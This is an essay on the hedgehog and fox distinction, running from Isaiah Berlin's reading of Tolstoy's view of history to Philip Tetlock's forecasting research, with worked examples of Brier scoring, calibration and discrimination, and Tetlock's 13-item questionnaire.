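# The hedgehog and the fox, from Isaiah Berlin's Tolstoy to forecasting research

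## The proverb and the terms used to score forecasts

The hedgehog and the fox are names for two types of thinker. A hedgehog explains as much as possible with one central idea, while a fox draws on many partial ideas and distrusts any single scheme. The names come from a line by the Greek warrior-poet Archilochus, who lived more than 2,500 years ago. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave it as "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, an American business school's online journal.

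The line's meaning is unclear on its own. Archilochus may have admired the hedgehog, whose single defence, rolling into a ball of spines, works against every trick of the fox. He may equally have meant only that creatures get by on different kinds of knowledge. He does not say what the one big thing is, and it was modern readers who connected the line to theories and prediction.

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a Riga-born British philosopher and historian of ideas, used the line to sort writers and thinkers, and above all to describe the novelist Leo Tolstoy, whom he called a fox who wished to be a hedgehog. Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used Berlin's two animals as the ends of a scale for people who predict political events. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the foxes among his experts forecast better than the hedgehogs. Berlin's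 sorting is a judgement about books that other readers can dispute, but Tetlock's claim rests on scores, so its worth depends partly on how the scoring works.

Both uses raise the question of whether anyone with one true theory or very great intelligence can foresee and steer the course of history. A grand theory is a claim that one principle determines how a large stretch of history goes. Some grand theories concern free markets or socialism, and some of the newest concern superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human.

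In *War and Peace* (1869), Tolstoy denied that Napoleon controlled events when he invaded Russia in 1812. The war had countless causes, he wrote, including every corporal's willingness to serve a second term, and great men are only "labels giving names to events". Some historians blamed the French failure at the battle of Borodino on Napoleon's cold. By that reasoning, Tolstoy replied, the valet who forgot to bring the emperor's waterproof boots saved Russia. He compared Napoleon during the occupation of Moscow and the retreat to a child in a carriage who holds a couple of strings and "thinks he is driving it". Yet Tolstoy also made a very large claim about history himself, that the war had to happen.

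### Forecasts that can be right or wrong

Nobody can score a prophecy whose author may reinterpret it afterwards. A probability forecast avoids this by attaching a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) to an outcome. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for scientists and journalists, Tetlock (2015) said a forecast also needs a well-defined outcome and time frame before anyone can score it. He described a check for this, called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. An example of a question that passes is "Will Bashar al-Assad remain President of Syria through January 31, 2012?"

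Much public commentary is too vague to score. Tetlock's example was the columnist Tom Friedman, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could set off a Russian nationalist backlash. Tetlock reported that when researchers ask people what "could" or "might" means as a number, the answers range from about 0.1 to about 0.85, so a warning phrased with "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Vague wording also causes misunderstandings within governments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The American joint chiefs of staff put the plan's chance of success at roughly 30% and wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy apparently thought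 it meant something better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to so strict a standard at the same seminar. People kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence, and he refused to answer because he considered the question ill-formed. He thought Friedman's real work was finding out what the questions are. Tetlock largely agreed. He wanted people like Friedman to supply questions for tournaments, but he conceded that some of Friedman's best ones were not yet precise enough to use. The standard excludes some large and interesting claims, at least until someone breaks them into smaller ones with dates.

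### Calibration and discrimination

A single probability forecast is almost never right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right about the odds. Over many forecasts, though, it is possible to judge two separate qualities. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, Tetlock scored his experts on both.

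Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, a scorer takes all the events to which a forecaster gave a probability of, say, 0.8 and counts how many happened. Perfect calibration at that level means four out of five, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. The most common fault is overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

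Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If she says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, she separates the days without error, but her probabilities are much too close to 50%.

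### The Brier score

The Brier score, the usual measure of overall accuracy, takes both virtues into account, and later tournaments used it to rank their forecasters. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 to check weather forecasts, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* traces its later spread to medicine and other fields. The score is the summed squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

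Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of a large forecasting tournament, work through a simple case. A question has two possible answers. A forecaster gives one of them 75%, which leaves 25% for the other, and the 75% answer turns out to be correct. Her score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

Had the other answer been correct, she would have scored (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. The scale runs from 0, for complete certainty in the right answer, to 2, for complete certainty in the wrong one. (Many authors count only one of the two answers, which halves every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

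If two people each answer a hundred such questions and one always says 50%, he scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on every question, whatever happens. The other always puts 95% on the answer she favours, and she is right 80 times. She scores a nearly perfect 0.005 on each of those questions and 1.805 on each of the 20 she gets wrong, for an average of 0.365. Her score is better than his, although she is overconfident. If she had said 80%, which matches her record, her average would have been 0.32.

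Overconfidence can cost a good deal more than that. Take the figures Tetlock gave for his experts and apply them to two-option questions: forecasts of 90% that come true 70% of the time average exactly 0.5, the same as saying 50% to everything. All the knowledge behind a hit rate of 70% goes to waste on the excess certainty. (This is only an illustration. Tetlock's experts mostly chose among three outcomes, such as whether a government would strengthen, keep or lose its position, and there an even spread scores about 0.67.)

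In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide an average Brier score into parts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives them as miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, and they combine as follows:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty here depends only on how often the events happen. If the answer is yes on a share b of two-option questions, uncertainty equals 2b(1 − b), which is greatest when b is one half. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and how often the events then happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency of events within each of her groups of forecasts and the overall frequency b. Both averages are doubled on this scale because each question has two possible answers. Older papers call miscalibration "reliability"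 and discrimination "resolution".

Suppose the bold forecaster favours "yes" on fifty questions and "no" on another fifty, and is right on forty of each. The answer is then yes on half of the questions, so uncertainty is 0.5. The table also includes a forecaster who is equally bold but knows nothing.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
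| Always says 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says 95%, right four times in five | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.365 |
| Says 80%, right four times in five | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Says 95%, right half the time | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.905 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecaster who always gives the same probability has zero discrimination. A forecast is useful only when its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. By that test, the bold forecaster's predictions are useful, but her imitator's are not.

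In Murphy's formula, "uncertainty" measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only how often such events happen. Scores can fall below it, and a clairvoyant would have a discrimination of 0.5 on these same questions and a Brier score of 0. Irreducible uncertainty, by contrast, is the part of an outcome's unpredictability that no added knowledge or skill removes. If there is any, it limits the discrimination that even the best forecaster can reach, and that limit cannot be determined from a table of scores alone.

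### What the score rewards

The Brier score has one property that makes it suitable for contests, which is that a forecaster does best by stating what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has probability q and announces p. The score she should expect is

2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper. Shading a forecast toward caution to avoid embarrassment worsens the expected score as much as shading it equally far toward drama to attract notice.

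Other proper scoring rules are harsher. Tetlock told the seminar that under some of them, a single forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen brings an infinite penalty, or "reputational death." The Brier score's maximum penalty is 2, so a forecaster can recover from such a miss, though slowly. The choice of rule can affect how hedgehogs and foxes compare, since whichever group gives more extreme probabilities will look worse under a harsher rule.

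Raw scores also depend on the questions. If only one in twenty of a set of events happens, a person who says 5% every time will average 0.095, far better than the 0.32 of the well-calibrated forecaster above, without knowing anything about any particular case. Mellers and Stone's forecasters could choose which questions to answer, and some might have chosen easy ones, so the researchers compared people question by question instead of by raw averages. The average participant's raw score was 0.30, while spreading probability evenly over all the options would have scored 0.53 (above 0.5 because some questions had more than two options). The researchers also averaged each forecaster's score over the days a question stayed open, which rewards a person who reaches the right answer early.

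An unconditional forecast concerns what will happen. Deciding how to act requires a conditional forecast, which concerns what will happen if a stated condition holds or someone takes a stated action. For one question in the same tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of another North Korean nuclear test before March 2014 if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. Only one of the two conditions could come about, so only one of the two forecasts could be scored. Tetlock counts this among the great limits on learning from experience, because history supplies no control groups. He observed that people in policy debates routinely invent whatever control group makes their own policy look good.

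The dispute about Napoleon is of this kind. To know whether he directed events, we would have to know what the army at Borodino would have done without his order to attack. Tolstoy was quite sure that if Napoleon had forbidden the battle, his soldiers would have killed him and fought the Russians anyway, but no scoring rule can test that claim.

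## Isaiah Berlin's reading of Tolstoy

Tolstoy mocked anyone who claimed to know why a battle went as it did, yet he felt sure what the soldiers at Borodino would have done under different orders. Isaiah Berlin thought a conflict of this kind lay at the centre of Tolstoy's work. He first wrote about it in a 1951 article, "Lev Tolstoy's Historical Scepticism", for *Oxford Slavonic Papers*. A longer version came out as a book, *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, in 1953, according to the essay's catalogue entry at Wolfson College, Oxford, where Berlin was the first president. The new title came from a line by Archilochus that Lord Oxford had quoted to Berlin. Berlin opened the book with the line but returned to it only occasionally, so the subtitle, *An Essay on Tolstoy's View of History*, describes the contents better.

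### Berlin's two types

In *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, Berlin (1953) divided people by how they live, feel and explain the world, without reference to prediction. A hedgehog has a "single central vision" that gives meaning to all he is and says, while a fox pursues many ends, often unrelated or contradictory.

Berlin's hedgehogs included Dante, Plato, Lucretius, Pascal, Hegel, Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, Ibsen and Proust, though he thought some fit the type better than others. His foxes were Shakespeare, Herodotus, Aristotle, Montaigne, Erasmus, Molière, Goethe, Pushkin, Balzac and Joyce. He warned that the division becomes "artificial, scholastic and ultimately absurd" if pressed. He offered it as a way to compare writers and a place to start investigating them.

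Berlin's example of a useful comparison was Dostoevsky's famous speech in praise of Pushkin, which presented the poet as a prophet with one universal message. Berlin considered Pushkin the greatest fox of the nineteenth century, with no such message. He thought one learns more about Dostoevsky from the speech than about Pushkin, because Dostoevsky was a hedgehog who had attributed his own central idea to the poet.

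Readers can dispute the lists. The Kirk Center's *The Tolstoy Locomotive* (1980), a long attack on Berlin's book, says Proust and Joyce have more in common than Balzac and Joyce. Berlin's warning covers cases like this, and his argument about Tolstoy needs only the two extremes.

### A fox who believed in being a hedgehog

When Berlin asked which type Tolstoy was, he found no clear answer, although Tolstoy had written more about himself than almost any other European author. Berlin thought this was because Tolstoy knew of the problem and "did his best to falsify the answer". He was "by nature a fox, but believed in being a hedgehog".

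Tolstoy's gift as a novelist is that of a fox. In Berlin's judgement, no author has ever had such insight into the variety of life. Tolstoy could convey the exact quality of a look, a pang of feeling or a whole family, so that readers seem to have the thing itself before them. But he valued this gift less than his readers did. In a letter written while he was working on *War and Peace*, he said bitterly that the public would most like his ladies and gentlemen, with their petty intrigues and small habits. He regarded these as the flowers of life, and he was looking for the roots. He preached a single standard for measuring everything. In *War and Peace* it was the simple, open soul of a good man, and in his later religious writing it was what peasants like or what the Gospels declare to be good.

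Most earlier critics had praised Tolstoy as a novelist but dismissed him as a philosopher. Ivan Turgenev called the passages on history in *War and Peace* "farcical". Gustave Flaubert complained that Tolstoy repeated himself and philosophised, and the critic Dmitry Akhsharumov thought it fortunate that Tolstoy was "a better artist than thinker". Berlin replied that Tolstoy was obsessed with history before and while he wrote the novel, and that someone so sharp was unlikely to have fallen for a doctrine that any of Turgenev's friends could see through. A commentator in *Tolstoy's philosophy of history* (2022) credits Berlin with showing that the novel contains a substantive and important philosophy of history. Berlin himself took the theory seriously for what it reveals about "a single man of genius", not as a guide to how history works.

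### The science of history that Tolstoy wanted

Berlin traced the conflict back to the young Tolstoy's hopes for history. Tolstoy wanted to know why things happen as they do, and he expected the answer to tell him how to live. Philosophy did not help him, and in one letter he called Hegel's writings unintelligible gibberish interspersed with platitudes. He trusted only concrete events that an ordinary person could check. Historians soon disappointed him as well. In 1846, when he was eighteen, he complained to a friend that history was a collection of fables and useless trifles, and asked who wanted to know that Ivan the Terrible's second marriage took place on 21 August 1562.

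In Berlin's account, Tolstoy saw clearly that a real science of history would need laws that, together with observations, let people predict the future and reconstruct the past, as astronomers do. He held that nobody had discovered such laws or ever would. He added that life as people know it, with its feeling of free choice, would be impossible if reason could govern human life.

Tolstoy spends much of *War and Peace* rejecting accepted explanations of history. He complained that historians pick out one aspect of life, usually politics, and treat it as the cause of all the rest, so their books hold "perhaps only 0.001 per cent" of what makes up the real history of peoples. Some of them explain events by the power of rulers without saying what power is. The political theorist's answer, that people obey a king because they have conferred their power on him, only repeats that they obey him.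 Other historians credit the influence of ideas, and Tolstoy asked how Rousseau's *Social Contract* could make Frenchmen drown one another. He suspected that professors exaggerate the importance of ideas because they deal in ideas. In a parody of a school textbook, he has Napoleon go off to kill Africans "for some reason" and then come home and order everyone to obey him, "which they did".

The novel's battle scenes serve the same purpose. Prince Bagration, a Russian general, rides up to the fighting near the village of Schöngrabern. Neither he nor anyone around him knows what is going on, but his calm presence encourages the men and gives everybody, himself included, the illusion that events are following his plan. He will later get the credit in the dispatches. Berlin saw a paradox in this, that the higher a person stands in the pyramid of authority, the farther he is from the ordinary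 men and women whose lives make up history, and the less his words affect it. Tolstoy compared the great man to a ram that a shepherd is fattening for slaughter. The ram walks at the head of the flock and may well think that the other sheep follow his will.

Tolstoy's best argument against the great commanders is that a general issues many orders during a battle, and events overtake most of them. Historians later single out the few that match what happened and treat them as causes. People tend to forget failed prophecies in the same way. The argument shows that famous orders are poor evidence of control, but not that orders make no difference. Finding out whether they do would require examining all the orders given in many battles, including the forgotten ones, to see how often the troops followed them and with what result.

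Another of Tolstoy's arguments is weaker. He observed that the more we know about the circumstances of an act, and the longer ago it happened, the less free the person seems to have been. He concluded that free will is an illusion produced by ignorance. Berlin explained the observation with the example of chess. Even with few pieces and fixed rules, it is hard to work out what would have followed from a different move. In real life each small change affects countless other things, so we soon become unable to imagine a different past. But this limit on our imagination does not show that the past could not have gone differently. An event may look inevitable fifty years later even though a well-informed observer would have been right to give it even odds the day before.

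Tolstoy accepted that an observer who knew every cause, like the one the French mathematician Laplace imagined, could plot the whole course of history. But he thought the causes were too many and too small for human beings to collect. In forecasting terms, he believed all uncertainty about events came from human ignorance, which could never be overcome, and none from the events themselves.

### Why Tolstoy could not stop

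Berlin thought these arguments too savage to have come only from an interest in historical method. In his reading, Tolstoy longed for one principle that would explain everything, but his eye for particulars made him reject every candidate. Each rejection was meant to bring him nearer the truth. As he came to suspect that there might be no such principle, he attacked the false ones harder because he resented the comfort they gave. Berlin wrote that Tolstoy "wished to be stopped by an immovable obstacle". Boris Eikhenbaum, the Russian critic whom Berlin ranked above all others on Tolstoy, similarly held that Tolstoy's lack of positive convictions oppressed him most.

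The theory also conflicted with the novel it was part of. In Berlin's view, the best pages of *War and Peace* are about private life, where people love, feel guilty and take responsibility for what they do. All of that assumes they could have acted differently, which is impossible according to the theory. Tolstoy sometimes tried to compromise by writing that a man is free when he raises his arm but not when he acts together with others. At other times he denied even this small freedom. Berlin thought Tolstoy never resolved the conflict. In the essay's last sentence, Berlin compares the aged Tolstoy to the blind Oedipus, a desperate old man wandering at Colonus.

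Berlin inferred Tolstoy's motives from literary evidence after Tolstoy's death. A reader can accept everything Berlin reports about Tolstoy's arguments and still doubt that longing drove them. Tolstoy may have rejected other people's theories simply because he thought they were bad.

### The comparison with Joseph de Maistre

Berlin also looked for the sources of Tolstoy's view of history. He acknowledged some influence from Rousseau, the philosopher Schopenhauer and the Slavophils, conservative Russians opposed to Western ideas. Tolstoy himself said that he had learnt all he knew about war from Stendhal, whose hero wanders over the field of Waterloo "understanding nothing". Berlin proposed that Joseph de Maistre (1753–1821), a Catholic royalist from Savoy, had influenced Tolstoy more deeply. Maistre lived in St Petersburg from 1803 to 1817 as an envoy of the exiled King of Piedmont-Sardinia,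 and he believed that only authority and constant punishment held society together.

There is solid evidence that Tolstoy read Maistre. On 1 November 1865, midway through writing *War and Peace*, he wrote in his diary that he was reading Maistre, and the next year he asked an editor for Maistre's letters and notes. A speech by General Paulucci at a council of war in the novel comes almost word for word from one of Maistre's letters, as do the French phrases in a drawing-room conversation about Kutuzov, the Russian commander.

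Maistre also wrote about battle much as Tolstoy did. He said that after a day's fighting, often nobody knows which side has won, not even the general. He thought an army of 40,000 could beat one of 60,000 if it had more courage, and that a lost battle is one the losers believe they have lost. In the novel, Prince Andrey says of the defeat at Austerlitz, "We lost because very early on we told ourselves we had lost". The French historian Albert Sorel had pointed out the likeness in an 1888 lecture, which Berlin thought scholars had unjustly neglected.

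Berlin's larger claim was that Tolstoy and Maistre had similar temperaments. Both were sharp observers who attacked liberal hopes, social planning and the pretensions of experts. Both wanted a single truth that criticism couldn't undermine, and neither could say what it was. Maistre looked for it in the Church, and Tolstoy in the uncorrupted heart. Berlin called both of them foxes by nature. He also warned against overstressing the analogy, since Maistre glorified war and considered the executioner the cornerstone of society, whereas Tolstoy hated war and believed it had ordinary causes.

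The critic in the Kirk Center essay denied any parallel between Maistre and Tolstoy. Maistre admired reason and thought revolutionaries had perverted it, while Tolstoy hated the Western idea of reason altogether. Maistre's religion rested on free will, which Tolstoy's theory abolished. Maistre also despised Rousseau and the idea of the noble savage and welcomed the Jesuits to Russia, whereas Tolstoy revered Rousseau and loathed the Jesuits.

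Berlin had already mentioned the quarrels over Rousseau and the Jesuits, so they do little to weaken his argument. Free will is a more serious problem for Berlin, because he put determinism at the centre of Tolstoy's theory, and if the critic is right about Maistre, then Tolstoy and Maistre disagreed about it. The critic also found a source in Pascal for Maistre's remark that opinion loses battles and wins them back. If so, Tolstoy could have shared the idea without taking it from Maistre. Tolstoy's borrowings from Maistre's letters still stand, and so does the likeness in tone. The claim that the two men were in the same predicament depends on how far one trusts Berlin's account of their inner lives.

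### Kutuzov and the sense of reality

Berlin noticed that Kutuzov, who commands the Russian army in 1812 and is the novel's wisest figure, does not fit Tolstoy's stated theory. If people fail to control events because they know too few of the tiny causes, as Tolstoy claims, a wise commander should know more of them. But Kutuzov has no more facts than his rivals and probably fewer. He also has no theory of war, unlike the German general Pfuel, whom Tolstoy ridicules along with his system. Other characters also come to understand something without discovering a new fact or law, including Prince Andrey as he lies wounded at Austerlitz and Levin, the landowner in *Anna Karenina*, as he works in his fields.

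Berlin argued that these people have a "sense of reality", which he described as "a sense of what fits with what". In his account, some of the world lies on the surface, where people can observe it, classify it and act on it by scientific methods. A larger part lies deeper and is the medium in which they live, made up of habits of thought and feeling so familiar that they hardly notice them. Nobody can get outside this medium to measure it, but some people are more aware of it than others. They know what cannot be altered and which plans must fail, though they can't give a scientific reason. Their knowledge is a little like a native speaker's ability to hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule.

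This wisdom is therefore neither a theory nor a store of facts. Berlin thought better science would never replace it, and that it was what Tolstoy had been searching for. Tolstoy knew such a vision of the whole existed and gave glimpses of it to his heroes, but he never had it himself. He saw only the many separate things, and so was "remote from being, a hedgehog".

Berlin wrote that a hedgehog's central vision may be more or less articulate, so his hedgehogs include both people with a system, like Hegel, and sages who feel how everything fits together but have no system. But only those who can put their vision into words can make claims that others can check.

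Kutuzov is poor evidence that anyone has such a sense. Tolstoy's early drafts, which relied on authentic sources, show Kutuzov as a sly and feeble old courtier. Later drafts made him a symbol of the Russian people and their intuitive wisdom, and Berlin called the final portrait "totally unhistorical". The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky had shown that Tolstoy more than once knowingly distorted the record to support his thesis. A novelist decides both what a general senses and how the campaign ends, so he can make the general's instinct as reliable as he likes. In real life, a person who can't give reasons for his judgements might be wise or lucky. Scoring his forecasts would help show which, but Berlin didn't propose this.

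### Is the sum of small wills a hedgehog's theory?

In Tolstoy's own theory, historians distort a continuous movement when they break it into arbitrary pieces and explain it by a few causes. An ideal historian would work as mathematicians do in calculus, starting with infinitely small units, the actions and wishes of each person, and integrating them to get the movement of the whole.

Tolstoy's theory of history looks very much like the work of a hedgehog. One principle covers everything from a family quarrel to the invasion of Russia, and at his strictest Tolstoy said that causal law must hold everywhere or chaos reigns. But the theory gives nobody any reason to expect one thing rather than another. A Marxist who thinks that economic laws drive history can at least say what he expects to happen next. Tolstoy held only that events are the sum of countless small causes, and he insisted that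 no one could ever work out that sum. The theory's main use is to rule out other people's theories. Berlin called it thin and thought it was all that remained of a despairing search.

Berlin also pointed out, in a footnote, that the theory conflicts with Tolstoy's gift for seeing how each person differs from every other, on which his whole sense of reality rested. Units have to be fairly uniform to be added up. We can add soldiers' weights, but it isn't clear what it would mean to add one soldier's homesickness to another's wish for a medal. If people differ as much as Tolstoy thought, his method for history could not work.

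The historian Nikolai Kareev had raised more practical objections in 1887, which Berlin reported at length. Kareev agreed that "power" and "national spirit" explain nothing when historians treat them as forces, but he thought Tolstoy went too far in denying that history could be a science of any kind. He argued that people learn a good deal about groups without first studying every member's mind, and that laws about society are only statistical probabilities. Napoleon was no demigod, in his view, but events would have gone differently without him. Kareev held that individuals have limited power over history, and that some have more than others. Berlin called these objections very reasonable, the most sensible anyone had made, but said that Kareev had missed the point because Tolstoy's trouble was personal. Berlin's reply explains why the objections would not have satisfied Tolstoy, but it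 doesn't answer them. Kareev's moderate position on who can steer history seems better supported.

Another of Kareev's suggestions causes Berlin more difficulty. Kareev thought Tolstoy had already done the adding up through art. The characters in *War and Peace* matter because each stands for countless others, who together move history. If that is so, Tolstoy's gift for particulars and his belief in one great whole work together in the novel, and the division between what he was and what he believed is less sharp than Berlin makes it.

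The Kirk Center critic similarly argued that Tolstoy wove his philosophy into the story and that Berlin treated it too much as a separate creation. This is only partly fair to Berlin, who quoted the historical argument from all over the novel and said that the conflict shows in the battle scenes. But the Bagration episode supports the critic, because Tolstoy wrote it to prove a thesis and it is as vivid and particular as anything in his work.

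The critic also thought that Tolstoy was a much more ordinary hedgehog than Berlin allowed, with the nineteenth century's faith in mechanical causes. In the novel Tolstoy compares history to a locomotive and says that we must study the steam, the bells and the wind to learn why it moves. It did not occur to him, the critic objected, that the main cause might be the driver. Berlin knew about this faith in science and called it Tolstoy's explicit doctrine. He simply did not believe that it was the view behind the novels, because Kutuzov's wisdom is of another kind. So the disagreement comes down to whether we should trust what Tolstoy said he believed or what his stories imply. (The critic accused Berlin of inconsistency as well, but partly on the strength of two passages in which Berlin was summarising Kareev.)

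Berlin's reading is hard to refute because it separates Tolstoy's nature from his beliefs. Berlin can attribute any variety in the work to Tolstoy's nature and any system to his beliefs. The best evidence against this reading would be places where the system improved the art, and Kareev's remark about the characters suggests that there are some.

### How seriously Berlin meant the division

Many years later, Berlin told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he had meant *The Hedgehog and the Fox* "as a kind of enjoyable intellectual game", and that people had taken it seriously. He added that every classification throws light on something. This matches the warning in the book. His description of it as a game is more believable for the lists of names than for the reading of Tolstoy, which he had first published in a journal of Slavonic studies and supported with dozens of references to Russian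 sources.

Others have treated Berlin's distinction both as a game and as a serious idea. The 2013 edition, prepared by Berlin's editor Henry Hardy, has an appendix with a parody by John Bowle, "The Owl and the Pussy-Cat". Wolfson College's *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (2022) announced a new edition with an introduction by Michael Ignatieff about the questions the essay raises for its readers, including whether they are "reconciled to the limits of human vision". The philosopher Peter Hacker reversed Berlin's description of Tolstoy for Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom he considered a hedgehog by nature who had made himself into a fox. Berlin also kept playing the game, calling his former student, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, a hedgehog. In 2007 Taylor admitted that he was one.

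## How a distinction about writers became a scale for forecasters

Berlin sorted writers by reading their books. Tetlock wanted to sort about 280 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, using a procedure that other researchers could repeat. He took most of the procedure from psychology, and the names and one questionnaire item from Berlin.

### The contrast before the animals

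Tetlock had worked on a similar contrast two decades before he used the animal names. Tetlock (1984) described a way to grade political leaders' letters, diaries and speeches for integrative complexity. Graders look for differentiation, or how many sides of an issue the leader recognises, and integration, or how far the leader connects them. People at the simple end of the scale judge events by a fixed, one-dimensional rule and decide based on a few striking facts, while people at the complex end see several dimensions in the same event.

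The simple end of the scale only roughly resembles a hedgehog. Berlin called Hegel a hedgehog, but a grader might well place him at the complex end because he tried to bring all knowledge into one connected system. Berlin's fox doesn't have to connect anything. In the definition that The Hedgehog Review (2006) quotes, a fox's many ends are connected, if at all, "only in some de facto way".

The scale owes more to research on the need for closure, the desire to reach a firm conclusion quickly and avoid ambiguity. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster published a questionnaire to measure it in the 1990s. In 1998 Tetlock reported that experts with a high need for closure were biased when judging how history might have gone differently. According to Mellers and colleagues, these experts welcomed imagined histories that supported their theories and rejected those that contradicted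 them.

In a passage that The Dish's *Pundits* (2011) reprinted, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs from foxes by how they got from an idea to a forecast. The hedgehogs started with a broad premise about human nature, society or economics and applied it to the case at hand. Their conclusions were confident and easy to label, such as the Keynesian prediction or the worst-case environmentalist one. The foxes worked from the bottom up and treated politics as a "messier inductive art". They mixed ideas from the left and the right and were less sure of their conclusions.

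### The thirteen items

Tetlock placed each expert on the scale with a 13-item questionnaire, which he printed in an appendix to *Expert Political Judgment*. He weighted the items using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying answers that tend to go together. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, which covers errors in thinking, reproduces the items and converts the weights into points. In the post's version, agreeing with a statement adds its points and disagreeing subtracts them. Some statements carry negative points, so agreeing with them lowers the score. The total runs from −54 for the purest hedgehog to 54 for the purest fox.

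| Subject of the items | Number of items | Example, in paraphrase | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own place between Berlin's animals | 1 | I am nearer the hedgehog or the fox | 7 |
| What politics and the world are like | 3 | Politics is more like a cloud than a clock | 12 |
| The commoner mistake in decisions | 1 | People drop good ideas too soon more often than they cling to bad ones | 5 |
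| Need for closure | 8 | I dislike questions that have many possible answers | 30 |

More than half of the points on the scale depend on need for closure. Someone with no opinion about politics could score 30 fox points by welcoming disagreement, tolerating vague questions and taking time over decisions.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought some of the items would pick out Hamlets, and asked whether foxes in Berlin's sense have to be indecisive. Berlin's definition allows a fox to make up his mind quickly, but a person who makes important decisions "quickly and confidently" loses four points. The effect is limited because the item closest to plain dithering, about seeing so many options that it is confusing, is worth only one point. Tetlock's factor analysis also found a second factor, which he called decisiveness, so the commenter had noticed a real difference among the items.

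The result is a number, so people can fall between the two types. The blogger who made the quiz reported in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* that he had scored −7, which he read as "weakly Hedgehog". The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits* describes the scale as a "rough cognitive-style continuum" with a model hedgehog at one end and a model fox at the other. Berlin had also allowed for degrees, but he labeled each writer without measuring where they fell.

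Tetlock nevertheless kept speaking of two groups. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, called them "overlapping yet statistically distinguishable". If a researcher divides a continuum into two groups, their averages may differ clearly even though people near the dividing point hardly differ. When Tetlock reports that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, he means that accuracy tends to rise from the hedgehog end of the scale to the fox end.

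### One question for a tournament

Mellers and colleagues used a much shorter measure, a single question, in the tournament they studied, which a research agency of the American intelligence services began in 2011. They referred to Berlin's "famous essay", described each type in a sentence, and asked volunteers whether they were more of a hedgehog or more of a fox "when it comes to making predictions". Volunteers answered on a scale from 1 (very much more fox-like) to 5 (very much more hedgehog-like).

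The researchers wrote that Tetlock's distinction "draws on need for closure", which they measured separately with 11 items. They also tested actively open-minded thinking, the habit of seeking and weighing evidence against one's own view, and expected the three measures to resemble one another. People who called themselves hedgehogs reported more need for closure, but the correlation was only 0.24, so each measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be low partly because the closure test was not very consistent, with a reliability of 0.55 out of 1, and a noisy test weakens any correlation.

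The long questionnaire and the short question therefore classify different people as foxes. Need for closure accounts for most of the score on the long questionnaire, but the short question doesn't measure it directly and depends entirely on how people see themselves. If the two give different results for how well foxes forecast, this may be why.

The average answer to the short question was 3.82, slightly on the hedgehog side. This average is hard to interpret because the paper also lists a highest answer of 6, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

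Asking people to describe themselves can also give the wrong answer. If Berlin was right about Tolstoy, a researcher who relied on Tolstoy's description of himself would have classed him as a hedgehog when he was a fox. People may also adjust their answers to get the result they want. One reader who commented on the quiz on Overcoming Bias complained of wanting to come out as a fox and being able to guess which answers would do it, and the blogger admitted that he had tried to correct for the same temptation. Tetlock's experts had less reason to adjust their answers, because they took part before he had published any result in favour of foxes.

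### From visions of the world to habits of reasoning

For Berlin, the content of a hedgehog's central vision matters. Plato's differs from Dostoevsky's, and a critic who ignored the difference could say little about either. Tetlock calls people hedgehogs regardless of what their central idea is. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives his finding as "How you think matters more than what you think." *Isaiah Berlin’s Hedgehogs and Foxes* (Frost, 2025) quotes a 2009 essay in which Tetlock says that the one big thing might be Marxist faith in class struggle, libertarian faith in free markets or a "techno-boomster" faith that people can find substitutes for whatever runs out. All of these people are hedgehogs because they deduce the future from their idea.

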